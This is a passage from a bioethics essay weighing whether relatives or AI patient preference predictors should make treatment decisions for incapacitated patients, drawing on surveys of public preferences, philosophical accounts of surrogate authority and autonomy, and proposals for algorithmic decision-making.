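| Ground | Why relatives may decide | Does it depend on accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic process | A court or a law gave them the role | No |
| Self-determination | The patient chose them, or would have | Only if she chose them for their accuracy |
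| Best decision-maker | They usually know the patient best and care most about her | Yes |
| Effects on the family | After the patient, the decision affects them most | No |
| Distributive justice | It would be unfair to ignore what the decision costs them | No |
| The family as a moral unit | Their lives and responsibilities are bound up with hers | No |

When Brock wrote, several studies had found that relatives predicted patients' wishes little better than chance. He still thought they would usually decide best, because no other class of people, such as physicians or court-appointed lawyers, had done better. A predictor that clearly outperformed relatives would remove that reason, but not his other one, that relatives tend to care how the patient fares. Their concern would still matter when nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted and someone has to judge her interests.

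The democratic argument for letting families decide still holds if an AI can accurately predict what a patient would choose, but it gives little reason to prefer families in particular. It rests on the general obligation to obey a legitimate law, and a legislature could assign the decision to someone else.

Effects on the family and distributive justice support a role for relatives more directly, but both arguments have problems. If Ms. P's daughter gets a say because the decision will change her life, she may presumably consider her own interests, whereas substituted judgment allows this only as far as her mother would have considered them. Brock also finds it hard to explain why relatives should gain a claim to a vote, or to have their interests considered, when a patient loses capacity, since nobody requires a capable patient to give them either. He thinks the main lesson of distributive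 justice is that there are limits to what a family must give, for example when a daughter would have to abandon her own life to nurse a parent with dementia. A committee or a program could also respect those limits.

Brock finds the claim that the family is a moral unit the hardest to state precisely. Some defenders of the PPP argue that, read strictly, the claim cannot be right. They imagine a 30-year-old who is unconscious after a car accident and can expect 50 more good years if given a short course of treatment. Nobody would let the family refuse the treatment because of the family's own preferences. Doctors would at least demand compelling evidence that the patient would have refused it, or that the patient had entrusted the decision to the family by endorsing whatever it decided.

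Brock declines to rank his six grounds because their weight varies with the case, for instance with how close the patient and relative have been. Self-determination is still especially relevant to a dispute about predictors, because it can apply even when a predictor is accurate and requires only the respect for the patient's autonomy that already supports substituted judgment.

### Whom people want

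Hospitals routinely turn to relatives, but Wendler, Wesley and colleagues noted in *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* that there was little data on whether patients want this.

In 2014, Frey and colleagues asked how people would want decisions to be made for incapacitated patients. They recruited 618 people online, most of them fairly young, and 50 people aged 65 or over from retirement homes. Participants imagined being either the patient or a relative, and ranked six approaches. A surrogate chosen by the patient came first, followed by a family discussion and a family vote. A physician and a surrogate assigned by law were less popular, and a statistical rule that follows the majority of similar patients came last.

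The legally assigned surrogate did surprisingly badly, given that this is often the person the patient would have picked. In the families whose accuracy the researchers measured, the two were the same person 41% of the time. Frey and colleagues infer that people value making the appointment themselves. If they are right, it matters to Ms. P whether her daughter decides because Ms. P asked her to or because a statute lists children after spouses. But participants may also have pictured the law choosing someone they would not have picked, such as an estranged husband.

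Rankings don't show how far apart the options are, so Frey, Herzog and Hertwig (2018), in *Deciding on behalf of others*, asked people to rate each approach from 1 to 10. They interviewed 2,010 people in Germany and Switzerland by telephone. Respondents imagined that they, or a member of their family, had advanced Alzheimer's disease or were in a coma and had left no clear instructions. Across both roles, patient and relative, the median rating was 9.3 for both a chosen surrogate and a family discussion, compared with 3.0 for the statistical rule and 2.6 for a physician. The table gives the medians for each role.

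| Who decides | Respondents imagining themselves as the patient | Respondents imagining themselves as a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chosen by the patient | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Family, by discussion | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Family, by majority vote | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Relative assigned by law | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Statistical rule | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Physician | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Respondents rated physicians no higher than the formula, so they probably weren't objecting to machines as such. Frey and colleagues conclude that most people value keeping the decision within the family.

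Discussion also scored somewhat higher than voting, by 0.6 points in the patient's role. Both leave the decision with the same relatives, so this difference is the closest these ratings come to measuring a wish for deliberation itself. It is much smaller than the gap of nearly six points between a family vote and the rule. People seem to care far more about having their family decide than about the method their family uses.

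The interviewers did not tell respondents how accurate each approach was, so these ratings don't show which approach people would prefer if accuracy were equal. They described the rule only as doing what most patients in a similar situation would have chosen, and many respondents will have assumed that it would be wrong about them. Frey and colleagues accept that a substantially more accurate rule might get more support.

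The preference for relatives is common elsewhere but not universal. In *Public preferences and priorities for end-of-life care in Kenya*, a street survey of about 200 people, 68% said they would want a relative involved if they lost capacity, and 29% a doctor.

### A rule that decides and a rule that advises

The low scores apply to using a rule alone to make the decision. A patient can reject that and still want her children to see a prediction, just as she might want a second doctor's opinion without wanting that doctor to take over. Frey and colleagues did not ask about combining a rule with family discussion, though they thought that knowing what the majority of similar patients choose could be valuable to that discussion.

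At a hospital in Washington, 1,169 patients completed a questionnaire that described a PPP as a database in which doctors could look up what similar people would want. When patients read that this information might make the decision less stressful for their family or appointed surrogate, 48% wanted the family to have it. When they read that it might raise their chances of getting the treatment they would want, 55% did. Frey and colleagues caution that the second figure may be too high, because the wording may have implied that a PPP improves accuracy, which research had not yet shown.

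Patients who read about better treatment matching could also choose whichever approach was more likely to give them the treatment they would want, even if their family then had no part in the decision. Only 13% did. Slightly more, 17%, chose another added option, which was to use whichever approach their family preferred. These patients trusted their relatives even with the choice of procedure. The surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed also tended to think that choice belonged to them.

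Patients also said how doctors should use the prediction if they lost capacity in a car accident:

- 54% wanted doctors to show it to the family and let the family decide (advisory use)
- 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family believed they would want something else (default use)
- 7% wanted doctors to follow it even then (decisive use)
- 15% did not want doctors to use it at all

About one patient in six skipped the question. Of those who answered, 69% left the decision entirely to their family, with or without a prediction, and another 18% wanted their family to be able to stop the program. These results fit the European ratings well. Most people are willing to have a predictor used, but very few want it to overrule their relatives.

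### Why they want it

Patients can want their family to decide without valuing the family's involvement for its own sake. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) reports how the same patients in Washington ranked their goals. Getting wanted treatments or avoiding unwanted ones was the most important goal for 39%. Another 20% put sparing their family stress or expense first, and only 15% put having their family help decide first. A quarter did not put any single goal first. A 2012 systematic review by Kelly, Rid and Wendler had found the same three main goals in earlier studies.

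These figures are a problem for Kim's claim about "most" people, because more than twice as many patients care most about the treatment as about their family's part in choosing it. Those who care most about sparing their family might even prefer a program. Still, at least 80% of patients rated six of the eight goals as important, so patients who ranked one goal first were not necessarily indifferent to the others.

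Defenders of the PPP add that patients who want their family involved often say this is because their family knows what they want. According to these defenders, only 21.8% would prioritize keeping the family involved if the family did not know. Even that figure may be too high, since some of these patients may still unconsciously believe that their relatives do know.

The figure counts heavily against the view that patients generally value family decisions regardless of the outcome. But the survey question is harsher than the equal-accuracy test, because it asks about relatives who don't know what the patient wants, whereas the test assumes relatives who are as accurate as the program. Someone who would choose a well-informed program over an ignorant family might still prefer her family when the two are equally accurate. So the share of patients who would object to losing their family under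 equal accuracy is probably larger than a fifth, though these surveys can't show how much larger.

There is also some evidence that people trust surrogates for more than their expected accuracy. *A qualitative investigation of selecting surrogate decision makers* concludes that many people would not choose a surrogate solely because they expected that person to make a substituted judgment.

### How much leeway patients give

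Researchers can separate trust from accuracy more clearly by asking patients who have left written instructions whether their relatives may depart from those instructions. These patients have already recorded which treatment they want, so their families don't have to guess. A patient who still lets her relatives depart from her instructions cares about something besides getting the treatment she listed.

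*Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning* covers 44 residents of long-term care homes. Of these, 21 (48%) wanted family and friends to follow their directives exactly if they lost capacity. Ten (23%) were comfortable with family and friends departing from the directives, especially if following them would cause their family undue burden or suffering, and nine (20%) were uncertain.

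The sample is far too small for a firm estimate, but the residents differed in whether they would allow departures from their directives. A resident who wants her directive followed to the letter needs her relatives only to report her wishes, so she would lose little if a program reported them faithfully instead. But if she allows departures, she has said that her treatment choice need not be final, and even a perfect prediction of that choice would not settle what should be done. In the terms of the earlier calculation, she would not give up her family's judgment even for a program that always predicts her choice correctly.

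But her reason may not be trust in their judgment. The residents' answers mention burden and suffering, so some of them may, out of kindness, be excusing their families from following their wishes if doing so would be too hard on the family. A program might be able to apply that exception if it had information about how the family was coping. A program would have much more difficulty carrying out the wishes of a mother who meant that her children should think it over and do what seemed right to them.

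### Predicting the wish to entrust

If families should decide because patients want them to, a program can try to predict that wish like any other fact about the patient. Earp and colleagues already intend the P4 to do this. If it estimates a 90% chance that Ms. P would want her children to decide, the doctors can hand the decision to them. The entrustment argument then no longer seems to be an objection to predictors, since a good one should predict whether the patient wants her family to decide.

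The feature may be hard to build. None of the 13 characteristics tested with the Washington questionnaire predicted how patients would want a PPP used in their own case. In the exploratory analysis by Frey and colleagues, age, education, income and household size did not reliably predict the ratings of any of the six approaches. A program with only such facts would give nearly everyone the majority's answer, which is to let the family decide, as laws that assign a relative by default already do.

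A P4 would have more evidence of whether a patient wants her family to decide if she had written about whom she trusted. Suppose that 70% of patients want their family to decide, and that a P4 predicts correctly for 80% of those who do and 80% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, following its predictions would take the decision away from 140 families whom the patient wanted to decide and leave it with 60 whom the patient did not, a total of 200 mistakes. Leaving every decision with the family would go against the wishes of 300 patients.

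Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If displacing a trusted family is more than about 1.7 times as bad as leaving the decision with an unwanted one, the simple default does better even though it makes more mistakes. Displacing a trusted family may be worse, because the hospital takes the decision away from the person the patient had in mind, and the patient can no longer protest.

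Using the program also makes the children's authority depend on its prediction. They decide because it gave a 90% chance that their mother would want them to, and if it had given 40%, they would not have been allowed to. Somebody must also choose the cut-off and decide what happens when the children dispute the result. If a daughter says "she told me she trusted us", her statement would be treated as evidence of her mother's wishes, and it might not be enough to let the children decide.

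### Whether a predicted wish counts as entrustment

Brock distinguishes two aspects of self-determination: making the decision oneself, and having it accord with one's preferences and values. The philosopher David Enoch draws a similar distinction between sovereignty, which is having the say over one's affairs, and non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. He uses it to explain why hypothetical consent matters only in some cases.

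Usually people both have a say in their treatment and are treated in keeping with their commitments. An unconscious patient can't have a say, but others can still treat her in keeping with her commitments. A prediction can help them do this, whether it concerns dialysis itself or who should decide about it. If Ms. P's life revolved around her children, leaving them out of the decision would fit badly with what she cared about, even if she had never thought about who should decide.

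But even if a program predicts that Ms. P would have appointed her daughter, Ms. P has not appointed her. Similarly, if a program shows that a man would have accepted an offer for his car, the buyer still does not own the car. Brock thinks that when it is clear whom a patient would have wanted as her surrogate, her self-determination supports that person, but with less moral weight than if she had actually appointed them.

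This weakens the reply that a program could hand the decision back to the family, but it weakens the case for relying on the program at least as much. Even if Ms. P would have refused dialysis, she has not actually refused it. If she never appointed anyone or gave instructions, neither her children nor the program has authority from her, and both sides must appeal to how well a decision fits her commitments. If defenders of predictors think her hypothetical choice of treatment should count, they can hardly ignore her hypothetical choice of decision-maker. Her children, however, cannot claim that she entrusted the decision to them if they have only a good guess that she would have.

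If the patient did appoint her daughter, the daughter has an authority that the program lacks, because her mother gave it to her. The program only estimates what her mother would do, and greater accuracy wouldn't give it that authority. An accurate estimate may give the daughter a strong reason to listen, especially if her mother left instructions to follow her own wishes, but it doesn't give the hospital a reason to bypass the daughter.

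Few people have appointed a surrogate. Only 36% of the German and Swiss respondents said they had done so, although they rated this approach highly. *Survey of the general public's attitudes toward advance directives in Japan* (Miyata, Shiraishi and Kai, 2006) found a wider gap among 418 people with an average age of 53. About 71% would have liked to appoint a proxy for decisions about their care, but 4% had done it.

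It is hard to know what patients want when they don't fill out the form. Many may not bother because they expect the doctors to ask their family anyway. They have not formally entrusted the decision to anyone, but they have relied on a practice they had good reason to expect. A hospital that switched to following predictions without telling patients would upset that expectation, and it could not treat a missing form as consent. If it had announced the change years earlier and made it easy to opt out, a missing form might be slightly better evidence of consent, though people who put off paperwork now would presumably still do so.

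### Whether this is autonomy at all

Some defenders of the PPP think that wishes about procedure deserve respect but have little to do with autonomy. They start from Derek Parfit's example of a man who meets a stranger on a train, learns of her ambitions and comes to want very much for her to succeed. If a friend of his then helped her, the friend might be doing something kind but would not be promoting the man's autonomy, because her success is not part of his life. These defenders count something as part of a person's life if the person acts to bring it about or is affected by it.

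Treatment passes this test because a breathing tube happens to the patient, but they argue that the surrogate's reasons for choosing it fail. They imagine a surrogate who can raise a PPP's accuracy from 55% to 75% by entering the patient's place of birth, which the patient was not proud of and did not want anyone to consider. Entering it goes against her wish, but they think it serves her autonomy because it makes her life more likely to continue as she would want. They think autonomy should usually take priority over such wishes, but they allow exceptions for patients with strong preferences about the process, including those who put their family's involvement first.

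The argument works fairly well for birthplaces. It is less convincing for the choice of decision-maker, because the patient herself appoints a surrogate to shape what happens to her later. By the defenders' own test, that makes the appointment part of her life. Being left in her daughter's care is also plausibly something that happens to her, unlike her daughter's private reasoning. A predicted wish to entrust the decision to someone passes the test less easily because she never acted on it, but the lesser weight Brock gives such wishes already reflects that weakness.

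They also describe a game show in which a contestant's spouse must guess the contestant's answers to a set of medical scenarios, with a million dollars for getting them all right. Almost anyone would want the spouse to use whatever method works best. But the prize depends only on matching the answers, so the contestant has no reason to care about anything else. If the contestant had instead asked the spouse to decide whether to sell their house, a program that guessed the contestant's answer would not have done what the contestant asked.

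### Entrusting the decision to a program

If a surrogate's authority comes from the patient's choice, the patient can also choose to keep her family out of the decision. Ms. P might have written that the doctors should follow a predictor and spare her children the decision. The entrustment argument would then favour the program even if it were no more accurate than her children. A program cannot accept a responsibility or act in good faith, as Brock requires of surrogates, so her document would work more like an instruction to her doctors than the appointment of a proxy. But it would still be her decision, and her children would be disregarding it if they insisted on deliberating anyway.

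The best way to resolve uncertainty about such wishes is to ask people while they can answer. Frey and colleagues suggest requiring people to name a surrogate or complete a living will when officials are already dealing with much of the population, such as when issuing driving licences. In their earlier paper they also proposed letting people appoint a group of relatives or friends, with a rule such as majority vote for settling disagreements. Rid and colleagues want clinicians to record how patients would like decisions made as well as which treatments they want. On a form based on these proposals, Ms. P could say in a few minutes whether her children may see a prediction, whether they may go against it, and whether they may go against her own instructions. Her answers would have an authority that no prediction of them could have.

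## What families contribute as families

Suppose Ms. P never said or cared who should decide for her. Her children then can't appeal to her trust in them. If the program also gives the answer they would have reached after two evenings of discussion, their deliberation doesn't improve the decision either. Some philosophers still think something would be missing if the children left the question to the program, because thinking hard together about what to do for her is one way a family cares for its members.

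Deciding for a patient is in some ways like writing a eulogy. If a son had a language model write his father's eulogy, it might produce exactly what he would have written. Many people would still think he should have sat down and thought about his father, whether or not his father had an opinion about eulogies. But a eulogy can't hurt the father, while a wrong decision about dialysis may kill Ms. P or keep her alive in a state she would have hated. So anyone who defends deliberation as a form of care has to explain what the family is supposed to get right.

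### Knowing a person without knowing her choice

In 2014, the philosophers Hilde Lindemann and James Lindemann Nelson argued that supporters of the PPP misunderstand the surrogate's role. The reasoning they attack goes roughly like this:

1. Relatives have the authority to decide because they know the patient.
2. They should use that knowledge to work out what the patient would have chosen, and then choose it.
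3. Studies show that they often get the patient's choice wrong.
4. Their authority is therefore in doubt, and they need a predictor.

Lindemann and Nelson think it is a mistake to assume that someone who knows the patient will know which treatment she would choose, or that a good decision reproduces that choice. If Lindemann and Nelson are right, relatives' low accuracy in predicting patients' choices doesn't show that they are bad at deciding for patients. A patient preference predictor (PPP) might still help relatives, but using one would hold them to the wrong standard and could make their job more stressful.

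The claim about knowledge is very plausible. A husband may know that his wife hates fuss, worries about money and would do anything for her grandchildren, yet have no idea whether she would want antibiotics in a permanent coma. She may not know either. The Swiss relatives in Frey's experiment predicted correctly about two thirds of the time, and it would be odd to conclude from their errors that they hardly knew the patient. But if the husband's knowledge doesn't let him predict her choice, it isn't obvious how it helps him decide for her. As long as the aim is to match her choice, a stranger with good statistics may do just as well. The argument therefore depends on the other claim, that a good decision can differ from the one she would have made.

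*Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses an argument by the philosopher Daniel Brudney that supports this claim. Brudney thinks that a hypothetical choice matters more for some patients than for others, depending on how consistent the patient's values were with one another and over time, how far the patient had reflected on and affirmed them, and how committed the patient was to them. A lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness scores highly on all of these, unlike a recent convert who isn't especially devout and has belonged to several other faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion, but Brudney would treat the refusal as close to decisive only for the lifelong believer.

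Defenders of predictors already accept a mild version of this when they say that a P4 should follow a patient's values and not his fear of needles. Giving the family a role that a program couldn't take over requires a stronger claim, that for some patients there is no existing answer to find, and relatives who decide well are judging how the patient's life should go from here. Ms. P's children might reason that she always put up with a great deal to avoid missing a family occasion, that she can no longer enjoy one, and that stopping would fit the rest of her life. A P4 with enough of her e-mails might produce the same argument, but it would be only a suggestion about how to see her life, and somebody would still have to decide whether to accept it.

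The stronger claim makes it harder to say when a family has acted wrongly. If relatives of the lifelong Jehovah's Witness approved a transfusion out of love, they would still wrong him, so a family's discretion must shrink as the patient's convictions become clearer. Brudney's questions are a reasonable way to set that limit. They give families the least discretion when the patient was most definite, which is also when a predictor is most likely to be right.

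*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices to the Newlywed Game, a television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that the studies miss how surrogates actually decide. A researcher who examined more than 1,000 medical discussions on behalf of patients with advance directives found that families and clinicians rarely asked about or described the treatment preferences in those documents (American Bar Foundation, 2019). They may have neglected the best evidence they had. But if most of the discussion is about other things, a program that predicts the patient's choice would replace only a small part of it.

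Moore and colleagues wonder whether the purpose of asking what the patient would say was ever to match care to her values. They suggest that working through the question together may be morally significant, but they don't explain why.

### Families with claims of their own

One answer is that the decision is partly about the family. John Hardwig argued in 1990 that relatives' interests deserve the same weight as the patient's when they are equally serious. If keeping Ms. P alive would cost her daughter her job and her home, Hardwig would weigh those losses against Ms. P's interest in living longer. In 1992, James Lindemann Nelson also argued that medical ethics should take families more seriously.

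Hardwig's argument is a reason to consider relatives' interests, but not to let them make the decision. A judge, or a program that had the facts, could take the daughter's job into account. The argument also applies to too many people. A patient waiting for Ms. P's bed may have more at stake than any of her children, but nobody concludes that he should join the family meeting. If relatives belong there and he doesn't, it must be because of their relationship with her.

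Theories of relational autonomy connect that relationship to the patient's own autonomy. Feminist philosophers developed these theories to oppose the idea that an autonomous person makes up her mind alone. In a modest version of these theories, people acquire and revise their values through other people. Ms. P may have worked out what she thought about illness by arguing with her sister while their father was dying. Her relatives would then be good witnesses to her values, but a program could in principle use their testimony.

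On a more ambitious version, part of being autonomous is having other people recognise you as someone whose say counts. An unconscious woman can't insist on that recognition, so she has it only as long as others keep giving it. Her children give it when they argue about what she would say as if she could still contradict them. But neither version puts the family in charge. Relationships can also undermine autonomy, and a woman whose husband always spoke for her might be better off if almost anyone else decided.

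Confucian familism gives the family a much larger role. In 1997, Ruiping Fan contrasted a Western principle of autonomy with an East Asian principle. The Western principle requires self-determination, values independence, and leaves it to the individual to say what is good for her. The East Asian principle requires determination by the family, values harmonious dependence, and assumes an objective view of what is good. On this view, a correct P4 prediction of Ms. P's own choice doesn't settle what to do, because the decision belongs to her family. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal by Li and others to adapt language models to the Chinese medical landscape, which might improve the predictions but wouldn't address this objection.

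Familism offers the most direct reason to keep family deliberation, and also the easiest to reject. Someone who thinks Ms. P's life is her own won't agree that her family may go against her known wishes for the sake of harmony. According to Earp and colleagues, people widely agree, even in cultures that prize individual autonomy somewhat less, that a patient's earlier preferences should carry some weight. A familist can accept this and still hold that the family should do the weighing.

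### What critics think a predictor leaves out

Other critics accept that the decision should be about the patient but argue that a program can't respect her as a person can. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object to the P4 even assuming developers have solved its technical problems. They point out that an accurate prediction could be pure luck. In their view, respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences and applying it, which takes rich experience of her and her life story. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect someone's autonomy, because that respect depends on people recognising each other as persons. Both men later helped build the Swiss predictor that did better than participants' partners, so they are not hostile to the technology.

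Earp and colleagues reply that a prediction can be useful even when nobody understands the patient's reasons. For example, if a patient has a firm preference about treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know that preference. They also doubt that families often understand the patient's reasons, since families frequently mispredict what the patient would choose.

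A patient's preference is a good guide as long as his situation is the one he had in mind. Suppose a grandfather didn't want treatment because he dreaded becoming a burden, and his family has since arranged good care that nobody minds paying for. A granddaughter who knows his reason can ask whether his preference still applies. Relatives can know what a patient cares about and still fail to guess which way he would go on a close decision, so their mispredictions don't show that they are ignorant of his reasons.

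Starke and Jox's point about responsibility is harder to answer. When a program helps with a diagnosis, doctors can usually find out afterwards whether it was right. Nobody can check an end-of-life decision this way, so whoever makes it has to live with the decision, which a statistical model can't do.

Herington and Kluger, two other critics of the P4, call such programs "stochastic strangers" in the title of their 2024 commentary. According to Earp and colleagues, the two worry about losing the collaboration and mutual understanding that shared decisions need. A stranger has no history with the patient and will probably never have to face her. Suppose Ms. P's children refuse dialysis, she recovers anyway, and she asks her daughter why they refused. The daughter can explain herself, admit that she was tired and frightened, and be forgiven or not. She knew on the first evening that her mother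 or her brothers might one day ask, and this will have affected how carefully she thought. A program could print its reasons, but Ms. P couldn't sensibly forgive it or hold anything against it.

This difference matters, but it doesn't show that relatives have to make the decision. A doctor who follows a prediction can answer for doing so. Her answer will be less complete than the daughter's, because she can say that the program is usually right about patients but may have nothing to say about Ms. P in particular. There is more to lose when a prediction replaces a surrogate the patient chose herself. *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction* (Um) regards the surrogate's decision in such cases as a way for the two of them to act together, which a predictor can't offer.

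Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, goes further and denies that a P4 can meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity. He argues that respecting autonomy is not the same as delivering the right treatment, and that stretching the idea to cover decisions patients don't make themselves causes trouble in ordinary medicine. For example, a doctor might reasonably believe that a capable patient would prefer to receive a placebo, and give her one without telling her. She gets what she would have preferred, but the doctor has failed to respect her autonomy. If matching her preference isn't enough in that case, defenders of the P4 need to explain why it would be enough when she is unconscious.

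Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that the doctor's deception took a decision away from a patient who was capable of making it, whereas an unconscious patient can't make a decision, so there is none to bypass. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees. Following the values a patient held while she had capacity respects her less than following her actual decision, but more than acting only on other people's view of her interests. They also object to Annoni's proposal that respect requires "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent", because this would rule out advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, and emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

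These examples are weaker than they look. An advance directive is the patient's own decision, and it falls short only because she couldn't foresee every situation. Doctors can justify emergency treatment by appealing to her interests rather than her autonomy. But the explanation of the placebo case seems right, and it is enough to answer the argument that matching an unconscious patient's preferences has no value.

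The prediction isn't decisive on either view. If Annoni is right, neither a prediction nor a guess by Ms. P's children can respect her autonomy. He would justify predictors by other goods, such as honouring the patient's unique identity and easing the burden on surrogates, but the family's care for her can compete with those goods. If Earp and colleagues are right, a prediction has some, but not all, of the force her own decision would have, so other considerations might still outweigh it.

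### The case for letting the program decide

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, don't think the family's role can outweigh an accurate prediction. They defend an "autonomy algorithm", a term they take from Camillo Lamanna and Lauren Byrne. It would predict a patient's choice from medical research, health records, demographic facts and social media, and would have sole authority to decide. The algorithm would decide only for adults who once had capacity, appointed no surrogate and left no directive stating their treatment preferences, and whose data reveal enough about their values.

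Patients who object could opt out, for instance in an advance directive. Hospitals would introduce the program gradually, first using it alongside the family, and relatives who disagreed with it would need to provide evidence. Despite the phrase "sole authority", the proposal falls between default and decisive use.

Hubbard and Greenblum apply the usual reasons for relying on relatives to the program. Relatives decide because they know the patient best and are motivated to act on her behalf, so, on this argument, anything that meets both criteria better should decide instead. On knowledge, they cite a study in which a program needed 70 of a person's Facebook likes to judge their personality better than friends did, 150 to do better than family members and 300 to do better than a spouse. On motivation, they note that surrogates often misunderstand the patient's condition, may be depressed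 or anxious, and have trouble separating her preferences from their own, weaknesses the program wouldn't have.

Guessing someone's personality is a different task from predicting which treatment she would choose, and in direct tests so far, programs have shown little or no clear advantage over families. Hubbard and Greenblum themselves also warn that a company could steer the program towards expensive treatments, and they want regulators to watch for this. But the more important question is what follows if the program is accurate and free of such steering.

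They consider the objection that everyone has an interest in close relationships, and that overriding relatives interferes with those relationships. They reply that the gain in patient autonomy would substantially outweigh this loss. They also argue that if the value of family relationships justified rejecting the program's answer, it would also justify overriding patients' own choices whenever those choices undermined such relationships. Nobody accepts that implication, so they conclude that the objection should be rejected.

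The parity argument leaves out how much is at stake in each case. Let V again be the value of a decision that matches the patient's choice. Overriding a capable patient's known choice loses all of V, and more if an actual choice counts for more than a predicted one. Replacing a family that is right 70% of the time with a program that is right 82% of the time gains only 0.12V on average. If the family's role is worth 0.2V, it outweighs the program's advantage but falls far short of outweighing the patient's own decision. Someone can therefore favor the family's decision over the program's without letting families overrule capable patients.

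The size of any gain for the patient's autonomy also depends on how much more accurate the program is than the family. If both would give the same answer, the program offers no such gain. Hubbard and Greenblum can then appeal only to side benefits, such as sparing relatives a stressful task.

Lamanna and Byrne worried that routinely automating these decisions would be dehumanizing. Hubbard and Greenblum answer that relatives who defer to a program keep their capacity to deliberate, just as a cousin does when doctors consult the next of kin instead. That is true, but if a hospital barred a father from visiting his daughter, he would keep his capacity for affection and still have a legitimate complaint. Hubbard and Greenblum also note that states make schools teach children basic mathematics whatever their parents think, and few people believe this has substantially curtailed the family's autonomy.

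Their better reply is that bringing the patient's values more accurately into the decision is itself humane. If Ms. P's children talk lovingly for two evenings and then choose a treatment she would have hated, they have not cared for her well. Defenders of the family who treat deliberation as care must also consider how it turns out for the patient. They can at most argue that its value justifies some loss of accuracy and, judging by the calculation above, that loss should be modest.

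### Estranged relatives, absent relatives and children

Suppose Ms. P's only living relative is a son who hasn't spoken to her for 15 years. In many places he would still be first in line by law to decide for her. If deliberation matters because it expresses care, he has little claim to take part, and a neighbour who has cooked for her every Sunday has a better one. The argument from care therefore supports involving the people who care for the patient, whether or not they are relatives. Letting an accurate program decide seems right if the only alternative is the son, but less clearly so if the neighbour is willing to help.

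Self-interested relatives are a different problem, because they may be close to the patient and know her well. Pope (2010) points out that state laws often allow clinicians to turn to a new surrogate when the current one exceeds their authority. In the Helga Wanglie case, a Minnesota hospital tried this with a husband who wanted his permanently unconscious wife to stay on a ventilator, but a court left him in charge in 1991. Even strong disagreement from doctors doesn't show that a relative is acting in bad faith.

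A prediction wouldn't show whether a relative is acting for himself rather than for the patient, either. In the earlier example, the family and the program disagreed in about 37% of cases. Suppose 5% of relatives are acting for themselves, and they disagree with the program in 60% of cases. When a relative disagrees with the program, the chance that he is acting for himself rises only from 5% to about 8%. That rise is too small to justify ignoring him, though the disagreement is a good reason to ask him to explain his view.

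If Hardwig is right, relatives may also have legitimate interests of their own. A daughter who says openly that she can't nurse her mother at home is asking others to weigh her interests, but she would be deceiving them if she said "Mum would have hated this" because she wanted to inherit the house.

Patients who have nobody have no family deliberation for a predictor to displace. Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way to approximate these patients' preferences than a P4 or something like it. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (2019), Sharadin raises three related problems with using predictors for them. Developers have to choose which facts about a patient to include and how much weight to give each, and several sets of choices may be reasonable. Two well-designed programs could then give different answers about the same patient, who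 would have no relative to notice or object. Earp and colleagues agree that such patients need institutional safeguards because they are especially vulnerable. One safeguard could be an advocate who visits the patient, questions the prediction and answers for what the hospital does.

Parents decide for young children without predicting what they would choose. A newborn, for example, has never had preferences about treatment, so nobody can ask what she would have chosen before she lost capacity. The usual standard is her best interests. Parents have an important role in applying it, but they usually may not make decisions that would foreseeably cause her serious harm.

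*Paediatric Preference Prediction* considers a program that would predict what a child will want later in life. Its example is Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure caused by chemotherapy. She refuses a transplant, though she will probably die within months without one. The case is based on a real British girl, Hannah Jones, who later changed her mind, had the operation and was glad of it at 18. One might think that if a program had predicted her change of mind, her doctors could have relied on her future choice the way surrogates rely on an adult's past values.

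The article rejects that comparison. An adult has a stake in what happens to her after she loses capacity, and plausibly a right to decide about it in advance. Hannah's future self doesn't exist yet, and whether she will may depend on the decision, so she can't have authority over it now. A predicted preference can at most help others judge what is best for the child.

A prediction of what a child will later want is hard to use in choosing her treatment. The treatment may lead her to develop values that favour it, so that she would approve afterwards of whichever option was chosen. Even if a program is right 80% of the time and relatives are right less often, that doesn't show that it improves on parents, because parents aren't trying to predict their child's future wishes.

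So parents at least have a role that doesn't depend on how accurately they predict choices. Ms. P's children don't have quite the same role, since they were never responsible for bringing her up and she had values of her own. But the comparison does raise a problem for Hubbard and Greenblum, who exclude young children from their proposal and allow that parents may have a special prerogative that overrides the algorithm. The obvious reason to treat young children differently is that they have no earlier autonomous values to follow. If that is the reason, relationships may also count for more when an adult's values don't settle the decision, for instance because she never had a stable view about dialysis.

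### Whether solidarity requires making the decision

Ms. P's children can support her by sitting with her, speaking up for her, listening to one another and sharing the weight of the decision. Most of this doesn't require them to have the final say. When a woman decides about her own chemotherapy, her husband can go to every appointment and talk it through with her, and nobody thinks he has let her down by leaving the choice to her. The same is true of brothers who advise the sister their mother appointed as her proxy, or of a family that gives evidence to a judge.

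It is harder to stand by someone when you have no influence. If the doctors will follow the program whatever happens, they can still invite the children to talk about their mother for as long as they like. The son who favours dialysis can describe what she was like, and the others may be glad to listen, but he can't usefully speak up for her because nothing he says could change what happens to her. He is properly heard only if someone who controls the treatment is willing to act differently because of what he says. Advisory use allows for this, and so does default use if the children's objections have a real chance of succeeding. Under decisive use, the children can still comfort her and each other, and they may have other choices to make about her care, but they have no part in this decision.

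Relatives can share the burden of a decision with each other and with people outside the family. The experienced surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed tended to think that because they had the responsibility, they should also have the authority. But one woman, who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, liked the idea of a PPP partly because other people's answers had gone into it. She thought it might be reassuring to feel that "you're not alone in this mess". Anonymous survey answers offer little support, and doctors could offer more by making a recommendation and taking responsibility for it alongside her. A program can't share the burden because it bears no responsibility, although its prediction may make the burden easier to bear.

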